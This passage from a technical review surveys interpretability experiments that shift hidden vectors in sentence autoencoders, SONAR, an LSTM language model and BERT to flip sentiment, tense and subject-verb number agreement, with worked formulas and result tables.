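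In a test on 500 artificial sequences of zeros and ones in five clusters, the plain and denoising autoencoders compressed each sequence to two numbers. Both reconstructed every sequence perfectly, but only the denoising model kept the clusters separate. On the Yelp sentences, the denoising model was 1.5 to 2 times as good at keeping sentences with similar wording close together. In the plain model, the five nearest neighbours of a sentence praising an attentive waitress included a complaint about a "bland and forgettable" sandwich.

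The argument explains why the two tenses of a sentence become neighbours. It doesn't show that the step from one to the other has the same direction for every sentence, as it must for a fixed tense vector to work. The evidence for a shared direction is the flip rate. At about 50 per cent, it suggests that the direction is only partly shared or that v is too short for many sentences. Shen and colleagues reported results with longer shifts only for sentiment.

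### The cost of a longer shift

The sentiment vector was also a difference between two averages, one over 100 positive sentences and the other over 100 negative sentences. Shen and colleagues scaled it by 1, 1.5 and 2 before adding it, and used a classifier to measure the sentiment of the output.

| Autoencoder | Multiple of the vector | Sentiment flipped (%) | BLEU with the input | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
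| Denoising adversarial | 1 | 36.2 | 40.9 | 40.0 |
| | 1.5 | 73.6 | 18.2 | 54.1 |
| | 2 | 91.8 | 7.3 | 61.8 |
| Adversarial | 1 | 7.2 | 86.0 | 33.7 |
| | 1.5 | 25.1 | 59.6 | 59.5 |
| | 2 | 57.5 | 27.4 | 139.8 |

Doubling the distance raises the denoising model's share of flipped sentences from about a third to over nine tenths, and leaves very little of the original wording. Some of that loss is unavoidable, since changing the sentiment usually takes several new words, but the content is lost too. In one example, the original sentence says that a customer loves the authentic food and will come back. At the normal distance, the customer still loves the food but will never come back. At 1.5 times the distance, both halves of the sentence are negative, which is the best of the three results. At twice the distance, the output complains about "pretentious service" and doesn't mention the food.

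The plain adversarial model seems to respond better to shifts here than it did for tense, and its sentiment vector works if the shift is long enough. Interpolating between its rows suggests that it would flip 36 per cent of sentences with a BLEU of about 49, which is better than the denoising model's 40.9 at the same flip rate. However, its perplexity would be about 87 instead of 40. Denoising mainly makes the text decoded from shifted vectors more fluent. After long shifts, the plain model's decoder produces fragments such as "the food is entirely and beef".

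An earlier model trained specifically to change sentiment, using labelled data, flipped 81.7 per cent of sentences with a BLEU of 12.4. The denoising model would have a BLEU of about 13 at that flip rate, although its text would be less fluent. A fixed vector computed from 200 labelled sentences can therefore match a specialised system on this trade-off, at least by automatic measures.

A later study showed the same trade-off, changing tense more reliably but keeping less of the source wording. Narasimhan, Dey and Desarkar (2022), in *Towards Robust and Semantically Organised Latent Representations for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*, also added a multiple of the mean difference, using a dataset of past, present and future sentences. According to a classifier, all six of their autoencoders produced the target tense at least 99.9 per cent of the time. Overlap with the source was measured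 with BLEU-2, which counts only single words and word pairs and runs from 0 to 1. The four models trained with input noise scored 0.26 to 0.36, and the other two scored about 0.1. For comparison, changing only the second word of a nine-token sentence would give 0.82.

The outputs did much worse with human annotators than with the classifier. Narasimhan and colleagues showed annotators the outputs of two of the better models for 200 sentences, and the annotators judged both outputs bad for 63 of them. It is therefore easy to get almost perfect flipping from a sentence autoencoder if other changes to the sentence don't matter.

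Narasimhan and colleagues also question whether deleting words is the right way to organise the vectors. "The food was good" and "The food was bad" both become "The food was", so deletion places sentences with opposite sentiments close together. They instead add noise to the word vectors, so the model confuses words with similar meanings. On tense, their model kept more of the sentence than the denoising model (0.36 against 0.26), and annotators preferred it in 59 cases and the denoising model in 45.

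Their criticism seems to apply less to tense. In their better model, the nearest sentence with a different tense was farther away on average than in the other model (10.9 units against 7.7), although having the same sentence in the other tense nearby should make it easier to change only the verb. Distances in two models are not strictly comparable, but this suggests that closeness matters less than whether the same step changes the tense of many sentences.

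### Following a classifier's gradient

Instead of moving every sentence by a fixed vector, Wang, Hua and Wan (2019), in *Controllable Unsupervised Text Attribute Transfer via Editing Entangled Latent Representation*, let a classifier determine both direction and distance. They trained a transformer-based autoencoder, then trained a small nonlinear network to predict an attribute from its vectors. To edit a sentence, they computed how the classifier's error with respect to the desired class y′ changes with h, and moved h against that gradient:

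h′ = h − η∇L(C(h), y′)

C(h) is the classifier's prediction, L is the error and η sets the size of the step. The procedure repeats the step, with η a little smaller each time, until the prediction is close enough to y′. If that doesn't happen within a set number of steps, it starts again from the original h with a larger starting η.

With a linear probe, this method would produce the same kind of shift as in the previous section. If the probe converts its score to a probability p, the gradient of the usual error is (p − y′)w. Every step then runs along the probe direction w, so the end point lies on the line through h and its reflection. The steps shrink as p approaches the target y′. Wang and colleagues' classifier is nonlinear, so its gradient can differ in direction between sentences and from one step to the next. The method also differs from adding a fixed vector, which is computed once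 from class averages, because it uses the classifier at every step and stops when the classifier's output is close enough to the target.

The method's weakness is that a shift could change the classifier's prediction without changing the decoded sentence. The method adapts a technique for making adversarial examples, which are inputs with a tiny change that fools a classifier but means nothing to a person. Wang and colleagues wanted larger changes that would carry through to the text, and tried different starting values of η on the sentence "really good service and food". With a value of 1, the output was identical to the input. With 3, the food in the output was still very good but the service was terrible, and with 5 the output was "bad service and food!".

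On Yelp reviews, a separate classifier that reads the finished text found the target sentiment in 95.4 per cent of the outputs. Human judges scored the outputs on average 3.6 out of 5 for the change of sentiment, 3.5 for preserving the content and 3.8 for grammar. The BLEU score of 24.6 compares the outputs with human rewrites, so it isn't comparable with the scores in the tables above. Perplexity changed little as η increased, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the accuracy of their autoencoder. They also mention failures in which the model merely adds a phrase that suits the target class.

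The same procedure could be used with a tense classifier. Wang and colleagues name tense as one of the attributes a text might have, but their experiments cover only sentiment and whether captions are romantic or humorous. No one has tested whether a path that bends with the classifier preserves more of a sentence than a fixed tense vector.

### A language direction that the SONAR decoder ignores

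Larger autoencoders have since appeared, including Meta's SONAR (Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot, 2023), which encodes sentences in 200 languages as vectors of 1,024 numbers and can decode each vector into any of those languages. The encoder and decoder are transformers with 24 layers each, but the decoder receives only this vector from the encoder.

Duquenne and colleagues ran into the same conflict between reconstruction and organisation as Shen and colleagues. When they trained the system to copy its input as well as translate it, the BLEU score for reconstruction rose from 28.6 to 94.6, but the vectors of sentences moved away from those of their translations. The closest match in the other language was wrong for 15.9 per cent of sentences, up from 1.3 per cent, and the quality of translation into English fell by almost half. In the final system, they made copying a minor task with corrupted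 inputs and added a term to the training objective that pulled the vectors of translations together.

In a small informal experiment from 2025, a trainee researcher encoded about 300 short English sentences and their Spanish translations. The two languages formed separate groups, and the step from an English vector to its Spanish counterpart had nearly the same direction and length for every pair. Adding the average step to an English vector produced a vector almost identical to that of the Spanish translation, but the decoded text didn't change.

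This is an unusually clear example of information that a network stores but doesn't use. There are no other copies of the information that could explain the failure. The shift is also unlikely to have been too short or in the wrong direction, because it moved the vector to where a real Spanish sentence would be.

The decoder's design makes the result less surprising. A separate token specifies the output language, so the decoder doesn't need to get it from the vector. And the source language shouldn't affect the output, since a good translation into French is the same whether the original was in English or Spanish.

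Duquenne and colleagues even trained the decoder to ignore this difference. In a last round of training, they froze the encoder, picked random points on the line between the vectors of a sentence and its translation, and trained the decoder to produce the translation from each point. The average step from English to Spanish runs along lines of this kind.

The source language could still matter for sentences outside the experiment. "I'm a bit blue" means something different from a literal Spanish sentence about the colour, and a decoder might use the source language to choose between the two meanings. The test covered only one pair of languages. Its sentences were short and written by a language model, and they may have been unusually easy to translate.

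Other shifts did change the text. The researcher encoded a row of filler symbols containing the word "dog", encoded the same row with "cat" in its place, and took the difference between the two vectors. Adding this difference to the vector of "dog a bit dog b" produced "cat a bit cat b". When both rows also began with "dog", the resulting difference replaced only the later "dog", turning "dog is happy dog now" into "dog is happy cat now". The vector therefore stores some information about where a word occurs, and the decoder uses it.

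A similar attempt to replace the verb "bit" with the noun "apple" failed, and the decoder produced "likes" instead. The decoder seems to produce a grammatical sentence even when the shift suggests a word that doesn't fit. All of this evidence comes from a handful of examples, without success rates. In the discussion of *Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders*, an online survey, its author described such arithmetic with SONAR vectors as "hit or miss (mostly miss)".

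A companion experiment trained linear probes on SONAR vectors to tell normal sentences from ones with jumbled word order. The probe was right 93 per cent of the time on new sentences, and a probe trained on English also worked in other languages. But the experiment didn't shift any vectors along the probe direction, and the probe's accuracy alone doesn't show whether the decoder uses grammaticality. A probe could presumably also tell English from Spanish, even though the decoder ignores the source language.

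### What a tense shift in SONAR would have to contend with

No one seems to have published an experiment that moves a SONAR vector, or one from a similar modern encoder, across the decision boundary of a tense or number probe and decodes the result. Related work gives some idea of what to expect.

Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026), in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, decoded points on the line between two restaurant reviews. The first described terrible food and slow service, and the second described excellent food and prompt service. A quarter of the way along, the text was almost unchanged. Halfway, the food was excellent but the service was still slow, and at three quarters the service was quick as well. Although the vector moves smoothly, the words change in jumps, and not all at the same point. A tense shift of moderate length could likewise change one verb in a sentence and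 not another.

Distance is also a poor guide to how much the meaning changes. In a long sentence about research grants, Kersting and colleagues changed "may be available" to "may very well be available", and the cosine similarity between the two vectors was 0.96, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Changing "may" to "may not" gave 0.98, so the change that reversed the meaning moved the vector less. Changing the tense may also move the vector only slightly, in which case a long shift would overshoot and alter other properties of the sentence.

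Numbers seem especially likely to change when a vector is altered. Kersting and colleagues added slight random noise to the vectors of two sentences about the cost of a regulation. The wording stayed nearly the same in all ten trials, but a cost range of $7.7 to $87 million became "$77–$87 million" in some trials and "$7,700 to $8,700" in another. Some of these changes may be ordinary reconstruction error, so a test of a tense shift should compare its output with what the decoder writes from the unshifted vector, not with the original sentence.

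The closest published edit comes from *Text Simplification with Sentence Embeddings* (Shardlow, 2025), which aims to make sentences easier to read. Shardlow trained a small network on about 488,000 pairs of complex and simple sentences to turn the SONAR vector of the complex sentence into that of the simple one, and then decoded the result. As in Wang and colleagues' method, the shift can differ for each sentence, but the network learns it from the sentence pairs, without a probe.

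On a standard test set, the edit lowered the average reading level from US school grade 11.7 to 8.3, almost matching the average of 8.2 for simplifications written by people. It was less successful at preserving meaning. On a measure of similarity to the human versions, where higher is better, the edited sentences scored 0.59, compared with 0.73 for a system based on the language model GPT-3.5. Without an edit, SONAR reproduces sentences from the same collection with a similarity to the original of 0.92, so most of the loss probably comes from the learned shift rather than the decoder.

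Flipping tense this way may work better in SONAR's successor. Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual SONAR*, trained it partly on artificial sentences that resemble a correct translation but differ in meaning, and penalised the encoder for placing them close to the original. If some of these differ in tense, past and present versions of a sentence should be farther apart than in the first SONAR, which would leave more room for a shift to land on the right one.

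## Subject number in a recurrent language model

Unlike a sentence autoencoder, which writes its whole output from the shifted vector, a recurrent language model takes in more words after the shift, and these can strengthen or undo the change before it affects the output. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) made an early attempt to change such a model's behaviour with a probe. They shifted its vectors just after the subject of a sentence and checked whether it preferred the right form of the verb several words later.

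### The agreement test

An English verb in the present tense has to match its subject in number, even when other nouns stand between them. In a sentence that begins "The average of estimates of the 10 economists polled", the verb must be "puts", because "average" is singular. "Estimates" and "economists" are distractor nouns because their number differs from the subject's. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would predict "put".

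The test gives a language model the part of a sentence before the verb, and the model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the correct verb form than to the incorrect one. Gulordava and colleagues built the English version from 41 real sentences with at least three words between subject and verb. They also made nine nonsense variants of each sentence by swapping in random words of the same grammatical form, so that the model can't use meaning to choose the verb form.

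Giulianelli and colleagues used Gulordava's language model too, a recurrent network with two layers of 650 units. It had been trained on Wikipedia text, but not specifically on agreement. It chose the right verb in 78.1 per cent of the original sentences and 70.7 per cent of the nonsense ones.

### Probes on ten parts of the network

The network is of a type called LSTM (long short-term memory). At every word, each layer updates a memory cell c and computes a hidden state h from it:

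new c = f × old c + i × candidate

h = o × tanh(new c)

The multiplications work coordinate by coordinate. The gates f, i and o are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at every word. The forget gate f sets how much of the old content stays, the input gate i sets how much new content enters, and the output gate o sets how much of the cell passes into h.

Giulianelli and colleagues ran the model on 1,000 sentences with five words between subject and verb. At every word, they saved these five vectors from both layers, and they trained a separate probe on each of the ten vectors to predict whether the main verb was singular or plural. The table gives the probes' average accuracy (%) on new sentences, split by whether the model went on to choose the right verb.

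| Layer | Model's choice | Memory cell | Hidden state | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Right | 76 | 74 | 68–69 |
| First | Wrong | 58 | 57 | 55–56 |
| Second | Right | 91 | 90 | 86–87 |
| Second | Wrong | 65 | 62 | 60–61 |

Number is easiest to decode from the second layer, which feeds the output. When the model chose the wrong verb, the probes did only a little better than chance. Hupkes (2020) describes the same experiment more fully in the thesis *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing*, and suggests that the probes' lower accuracy in these cases is itself a sign that the model uses what they detect. But some sentences may be hard for both the model and the probes. Hupkes intervenes mainly because a probe might compute the number from information that the network never combines in this way.

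### The encoding changes after the subject

The probes were most accurate at the subject and the verb, and less accurate in between. To find out whether the encoding itself changes, Giulianelli and colleagues trained a separate probe on the second layer's memory cell at each word from the subject to the verb. They then tested every probe at every position, since a probe trained at one word would work at all the others if the network encoded number the same way throughout. In these sentences, the distractor came three words after the subject, and the verb came three words after that.

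The probe trained at the subject worked poorly on later words, and the probe trained at the verb worked poorly on earlier ones. The probes trained at the words in between worked well at each other's positions. The network therefore seems to encode number in one way at the subject and in another, more stable way afterwards. A direction that works at the subject may have little effect three words later.

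In sentences where the model chose the wrong verb, the probes were already less accurate at the subject and the next word, before the distractor appeared. After the distractor, their accuracy fell below chance. This is why Giulianelli and colleagues intervened at the subject.

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, found a likely cause of the change in encoding. They set each of the same network's 1,300 units to zero, one at a time. Only two units were crucial when a distractor stood between subject and verb. Removing one lowered accuracy from 92 to 48 per cent on sentences with a plural subject and a singular distractor, like "the boys near the car greet the guy". Removing the other lowered it from 87 to 54 per cent on sentences with a singular subject and a plural distractor.

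The rest of the network also encodes number, but much of this information concerns the most recent noun. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear probe at the subject on all units except the two long-range units, and tested it on sentences with a distractor. It worked for a few words, then gave almost perfectly reversed predictions at the distractor. Probes that used either long-range unit alone stayed accurate. A probe trained at the subject on the whole vector can draw on both kinds of unit, because at that point the subject is the most recent noun. If it does, its direction mixes units that keep the subject's number until the verb with units that soon change to the distractor's number.

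### One gradient step after the subject

For the intervention, Giulianelli and colleagues trained four probes, one for the memory cell and one for the hidden state in each layer. They ran the model on a test sentence, paused it after the subject and computed each probe's error against the correct number. They then moved the vectors one step against the gradient of this error and let the model process the rest of the sentence. They chose the step size η of 0.5 by trial.

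Let p be the probability of a plural subject that a logistic probe computes from its score s, and let y be 1 if the subject is plural and 0 if it is singular. (Here h stands for whichever vector the probe uses.) The usual error for such a probe is the cross-entropy:

L = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

Its derivative with respect to s is p − y, and the derivative of s with respect to h is w. The gradient is therefore (p − y)w, as it would be in Wang and colleagues' method with a linear probe, and the step is

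h′ = h + η(y − p)w

The step is in the probe direction and has length η|y − p|‖w‖, so with η = 0.5 it can't be longer than half the length of w. The table shows how the step affects vectors for a plural subject if ‖w‖ is 2.

| Score before | Probability of plural | Distance moved | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | −1.09 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 1.54 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.09 |

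The vector with a score of −3 moves furthest but stays on the wrong side, because the boundary is 1.5 units away. The vector with a score of 3 barely moves, since the probe already assigns a high probability to the right answer.

Giulianelli and colleagues don't specify the error function, but they mention the "delta rule", a term usually associated with squared error. Squared error would multiply the step by another factor of p(1 − p). This keeps the direction the same but makes the step tiny when the probe is confidently wrong. At a score of −3, the vector would move 0.04 units instead of 0.95. With either error function, the step may not cross the boundary.

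The shift necessarily made the probes more accurate at the subject, but the improvement lasted through the following words and grew in some parts of the network. It also appeared in the gates, which Giulianelli and colleagues had not shifted directly.

The equation for the memory cell helps explain this. Leaving aside indirect effects, the network multiplies a change in one coordinate of c by that coordinate's forget gate at every new word. After five words, 95 per cent of the change is left if the gate is 0.99, but only 3 per cent if it is 0.5. In the two long-range units, the forget gate stays high and the input gate low most of the way from subject to verb. Any part of the shift that falls on these units could therefore survive the distractor.

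### What the improvement supports

With the shift, the model chose the right verb in 35 of the 41 original sentences (85.4 per cent), up from 32 (78.1 per cent), and in 279 of the 369 nonsense variants (75.6 per cent), up from 261 (70.7 per cent). The first gain could easily be chance. If the shift tipped three close decisions at random, all three would go the right way one time in eight. The second gain is better evidence, though the nine variants of each sentence share its structure and so are not independent tests.

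To check for side effects, Giulianelli and colleagues also compared the model's perplexity on a small set of sentences with and without the shift, and found no strong differences. In their example, "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the unshifted model slightly preferred "suggest" to "suggests". The shift reversed this preference, mostly by making "suggest" less likely, and hardly affected the probabilities of "in" and "2003".

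The shift always pushes towards the correct number, so the experimenter has to know the answer in advance and cannot use the method to make the model more accurate on new text. The gain does suggest that the direction of the shift matters, because a general disturbance would not be expected to favour the correct verb. This supports the conclusion that the model uses at least some of what the probes detect.

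A stricter test would push the vectors of correctly handled sentences towards the wrong number and see whether the verb changes. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, came closer by using sentences with two valid readings. "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling" allows both "was" and "were", depending on whether the woman saw only the boy or both. They pushed the vectors of BERT, a transformer, towards each reading in turn, taking gradient steps until the probe's error stopped falling. The resulting predictions suggested that BERT used the sentence structure the probes detected. A version trained to answer questions apparently did not use it, although the probes were accurate there too.

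In Giulianelli and colleagues' experiment, the model still chose the wrong verb in 6 of the original sentences and 90 of the nonsense ones. A single step may have been too short for some of these, and other errors may arise after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues found that the two long-range units almost always held the right number, even when the network chose the wrong verb. They suspect interference from the units that track the most recent noun. A shift at the subject can't stop a later distractor from changing those units, so the remaining errors are only weak evidence against the probe direction.

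### A shift without a probe

The probe determines both the direction and the size of the gradient step. If the probe assigns high probability to the correct number, the vector hardly moves, even if the model is about to predict the wrong verb. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (May 2026) objects to such methods more broadly, because a probe imposes its own boundary on the hidden vector, and this boundary may not match how the model uses the property to predict the next word.

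The paper's alternative takes the direction from the model's own output layer. This layer has a vector u for each word in the vocabulary, and it scores a word by multiplying u with the last hidden vector and adding a constant. To change "is" to "are", the method increases the difference between their scores:

h′ = h + α(u_are − u_is)

The experiments repeat this step 30 times with α = 1. Because the gradient is the same each time, the steps add up to one fixed vector for each pair of verbs. Subtracting u_is matters because moving towards "are" alone may also raise the score of "is".

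The tests used Wikipedia sentences from the same collection as Giulianelli and colleagues' training data. Three scores from 0 to 1 measure success. Completeness is the probability that a separate probe assigns to the intended number after the shift. Selectivity measures how little the shift changes another probe's prediction about the number of a nearby noun that isn't the subject. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two. Canby, Davies and colleagues chose this mean because it heavily penalises a shift that has perfect selectivity only because it does nothing (*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, 2024).

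The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. AlterRep pushes the vector across the boundaries of linear probes, and the last two methods follow a probe's gradient.

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between word scores | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| One gradient step | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Repeated gradient steps | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.47 |

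Without the term for the original verb, the first method's completeness fell to 0.74. In the much smaller Pythia-70M, the full method had a reliability of 0.89, compared with 0.49 for AlterRep. It was also among the best methods on most of the other grammatical tasks.

These results don't establish that the probe directions differ from what the model uses. All the scores come from probes, and the paper did not evaluate the model's text. Even a changed verb would be weak evidence of what the model uses, because the shift is in the last layer. Each step there raises the score of "are" relative to "is" by α‖u_are − u_is‖², whether or not the model uses an encoding of subject number. Giulianelli and colleagues shifted the vectors several words before the verb, so the change could affect the choice of verb only if the network carried it forward. Their improvement is smaller, but it is better evidence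 of what the network uses.

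## Subject number in BERT

In a transformer, shifting only the subject's hidden vector may miss copies of the subject's grammatical number in the vectors of other words. Research on BERT, a 12-layer transformer that Google released in 2018, gives the fullest picture of where experimenters have to apply the shift. It also includes the clearest published case of reversing a grammatical property with directions from linear probes.

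BERT learned to predict words hidden by a special marker, and it uses the words on both sides to do so. The agreement test therefore hides the verb, as in "The author that the teachers admire ___ happy", where BERT should give "is" a higher probability than "are".

### Removing one probe direction after another

A single probe may not capture everything that the hidden vectors encode about a property. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, which collects several directions:

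1. Train a linear probe on the hidden vectors.
2. Remove the component along the probe direction w from every vector: h′ = h − ((w·h)/‖w‖²) w.
3. Train a new probe on the resulting vectors, and repeat until no probe does better than always guessing the more common class.

Each new probe can use only the remaining information, so its direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Together, the directions span a subspace.

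The earlier example with two numbers shows why removing one direction may not be enough. Past-tense vectors were (1, 1), present-tense vectors were (−1, −1), the network used only the first number, and the probe had w = (1, 3). Removing the component along w leaves (0.6, −0.2) for the past and (−0.6, 0.2) for the present. The probe's score is now zero for every sentence, but the first number still has the right sign, so the network produces the right tense. A second probe has the direction (3, −1), and removing the component along that direction as well leaves (0, 0) for both tenses.

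The method removes only what a linear probe can detect. After Ravfogel and colleagues used 35 rounds to remove gender from word vectors, the accuracy of a linear classifier fell from 100 to 49.3 per cent, but a classifier with a hidden layer still reached 85.0 per cent. Less information about number may remain. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that linear erasure removed most of the information about verb number, by an information-theoretic measure.

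Removing many directions can also do unnecessary damage. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that removing just the direction of the mean difference hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds did, and disturbed the similarities between other words less. (In the example, the mean difference is (2, 2), and removing the component along it gives (0, 0) in one step.)

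*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about language models. In two of its three tests, removing random directions harmed the model's performance on its main task more than removing the directions found by iterative nullspace projection. Removing random directions did not do more harm than removing the mean difference or using LEACE, a formula that erases linear information while changing the vectors as little as possible.

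### Erasure and reversal

Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, use one formula for both erasing and reversing a property. Let b₁ to bₖ be the directions from iterative nullspace projection, each scaled to length 1, and let λⱼ = h·bⱼ be the coordinate of h along bⱼ. The shifted vector is

h′ = h − α(λ₁b₁ + … + λₖbₖ)

Each coordinate λⱼ becomes (1 − α)λⱼ, and the rest of h stays the same. With α = 1, the coordinates become zero, which erases the property. With α = 2, they change sign, which should reverse it.

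If half of the test sentences have singular subjects, erasing number should bring agreement accuracy to about 50 per cent, and reversing it should bring accuracy close to zero. A result near zero is much stronger evidence, because a model that the shift has merely damaged might score 50 per cent by chance but wouldn't consistently produce the wrong verb. A score of 50 per cent could also mean that number flipped in half of the sentences and didn't change in the rest.

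Using several directions can make a reversal work when a single probe fails. In the two-number example, reflection along w alone doesn't change the tense, but reversing both directions turns (1, 1) into (−1, −1), the vector of a present-tense sentence. But the two directions span the whole space, so reversing both would also reverse anything else the vector encoded. In BERT, whose vectors have 768 coordinates, the same would happen after 768 rounds. An experimenter therefore needs enough directions to capture the property but not so many that they capture much else.

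### Two earlier studies

In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) developed AlterRep, the reversal method from the comparison on Llama-3. They used it to change whether BERT represented a word as inside a relative clause, rather than the word's number, and measured the effect on agreement. In "The skater that the officers love ___ happy", the relative clause is "that the officers love". If BERT took the masked verb to be part of that clause, it should match the verb to "officers" and prefer "are".

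The training sentences used only past-tense verbs, to keep number agreement out of the probe directions. Ravfogel and colleagues shifted the vector at the masked verb along eight directions, in one layer at a time. On sentences whose two nouns differed in number, the probability of the wrong verb was about 8 per cent before the shift. It rose most at layer 7, by 14 percentage points. The shift had the expected effect only in layers 5 to 8, although probes were over 90 per cent accurate in every layer above the word embeddings. Shifts in random subspaces did not produce this pattern.

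BERT therefore seems to use the encoding of clause boundaries in its middle layers, but changing this encoding was usually not enough to change the verb. Hao and Linzen interpret such small effects as a sign that other, possibly nonlinear, encodings matter more. Their own larger effect is not directly comparable, though, because a clause boundary influences the verb only indirectly, by determining which noun is its subject.

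In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) studied number itself, but erased it instead of reversing it. They applied iterative nullspace projection to sentences from Wikipedia, at one layer and one position at a time. In the layers above the word embeddings, this removed 13 to 70 directions per layer. The table shows how many percentage points of agreement accuracy BERT lost.

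| Layer | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number erased at the subject | 32 | 27 | 28 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Number erased at the hidden verb | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 29 | 33 | 23 |

Removing the same number of random directions caused a loss of at most 1 point in layers above layer 0, so the number of directions removed does not explain the losses. The subject's vector matters up to about layer 8, and the hidden verb's vector matters after that.

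Erasing the subject's number at the hidden verb in layers 7 and 8 had no effect, even though a probe could by then read the number from that position almost perfectly. This null result is misleading, probably because the next layers could get the number again from other words.

Lasri and colleagues also found that BERT encodes number differently in nouns and verbs. Erasing the noun directions at the hidden verb or the verb directions at the subject had almost no effect on agreement. A probe trained on nouns can therefore miss the encoding BERT uses at the verb.

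### Reversing number at every position

Hao and Linzen tested reversal on BERT with sentences from the relative-clause study. They trained their probes on 4,000 vectors from the subject's position, half singular and half plural, and repeated the experiment five times with new samples. They tried strengths α of 2, 3 and 5 with k = 2, 4 and 8 directions, shifting either the vectors at every position in a layer or only the subject's vector.

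The best combination was α = 5 and k = 8. Before the shift, BERT chose the right verb in 91.7 per cent of sentences. When Hao and Linzen shifted every position at layer 8, it chose the wrong verb in 84.6 per cent. Smaller values of α and k gave the same overall pattern but weaker effects.

Accuracy of about 15 per cent is far below chance, so the shift must have reversed something that BERT uses to choose the verb. This is much stronger evidence than the small gain in the recurrent model. Hao and Linzen go further and conclude that the linear encoding fully determines the verb form, but the strength of the shift is a reason to doubt this.

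### What a strength of 5 implies

Setting α = 5 multiplies each coordinate by −4, while a reflection (α = 2) multiplies it by −1. Reflection should be enough if the eight directions captured the whole encoding and the two classes were mirror images. BERT might need a longer shift for at least two reasons.

The midpoint between singular and plural subjects may not be at zero, but the formula ignores the probe's constant b and measures every coordinate from zero. Suppose plural subjects have an average coordinate of 3 along some direction and singular subjects average −1, so the midpoint is 1. With α = 2, an average singular subject moves from −1 only to the midpoint. With α = 5, it moves to 4, past the plural average.

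The eight directions may also capture only part of the encoding. Suppose that the later layers simply add up all the evidence about the subject's number, and that a fraction r of it lies in the shifted directions. The shift multiplies this part by 1 − α and leaves the rest alone, so the total becomes

(1 − r) + r(1 − α) = 1 − αr

times its original value. The verb flips if αr is greater than 1. With α = 2, the directions must contain more than half of the evidence, but with α = 5, more than a fifth is enough. BERT isn't this simple, but the calculation shows that a flip at α = 5 doesn't rule out substantial evidence elsewhere. It is good evidence that BERT uses these directions, and weaker evidence that it uses nothing else.

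Such a long shift may also produce vectors unlike any that BERT normally computes. Ravfogel and colleagues shifted just as far, with a strength of 4 on a scale where 1 is an exact reflection. They also saw more errors in control sentences, where the clause boundary shouldn't matter, at a strength of 8 and, to a lesser extent, at 6. Hao and Linzen's strength is below both, but the strength at which such errors increase could be different for subject number.

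### Where the subject's number is encoded

Shifting only the subject's vector at layer 8 had a much weaker effect than shifting every position. BERT still chose the right verb in 57.5 per cent of sentences. That figure is probably an average over two kinds of sentence that behave differently, although it looks like the result of erasure.

In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" reveals the subject's number. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" also reveals it. Hao and Linzen call this second source a redundant cue.

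Without a redundant cue, shifting the subject alone in any of layers 0 to 6 brought accuracy close to zero, as shifting every position did. Shifting the subject alone had no effect when there was a redundant cue, presumably because BERT could still get the right number from "admires" or from other words that had already received it.

Shifting both the subject and "admires" didn't work either. Hao and Linzen conclude that BERT spreads the number to additional positions when there are several cues. The results of Lasri and colleagues suggest another possible reason. The probes learned their directions from nouns, and these directions may not capture the number in a verb's vector. If so, the shift may have left the cue in "admires" largely intact.

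Lasri and colleagues have more direct evidence that number spreads to other words. They blocked attention between chosen positions over ranges of layers. Accuracy fell by only about 10 percentage points when the hidden verb could not attend to the subject, but by up to 40 points when no word could. A large part of the information must therefore reach the verb through other words. Blocking attention in a single layer had almost no effect.

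*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes a much smaller network that behaved differently, a two-layer transformer trained on sentences without redundant cues. It chose the right verb over 99 per cent of the time. In three of four training runs, cutting the attention link from the verb to the subject in one layer lowered accuracy to about 50 per cent. In the fourth, the network also used the other layer, and accuracy collapsed only when both links were cut. This fits the idea that redundant cues make a network more likely to spread subject number over several positions, but a two-layer network also has fewer places to store copies.

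In BERT's layers 10 to 12, the original shift had no effect, even when applied at every position. Hao and Linzen suspected that the probes had learned the wrong directions because they had been trained only on vectors from the subject's position. They then trained new probes on vectors from the main verb's position and used them to shift the masked verb's vector. At layer 12, this reduced accuracy to 7.6 per cent.

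The earlier shift had already changed the vector at the hidden verb, as it needed to, but it failed because the probes had been trained on vectors from the wrong position. Someone who had stopped after the first experiment might have concluded that the upper layers don't use a linear encoding of number.

The largest effect in the study, 7.6 per cent, comes from shifting vectors in the last layer, but last-layer shifts reveal little about how the model works out the subject's number. The reversal at layer 8 is more informative because four more layers process the shifted vectors.

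### Side effects, replication and limits

Hao and Linzen treated words other than nouns and verbs as neutral with respect to number, and shifted these words' vectors to check for side effects. BERT's perplexity on these words didn't change. When they used a random eight-dimensional subspace instead, perplexity rose by a factor of 52.8 on average.

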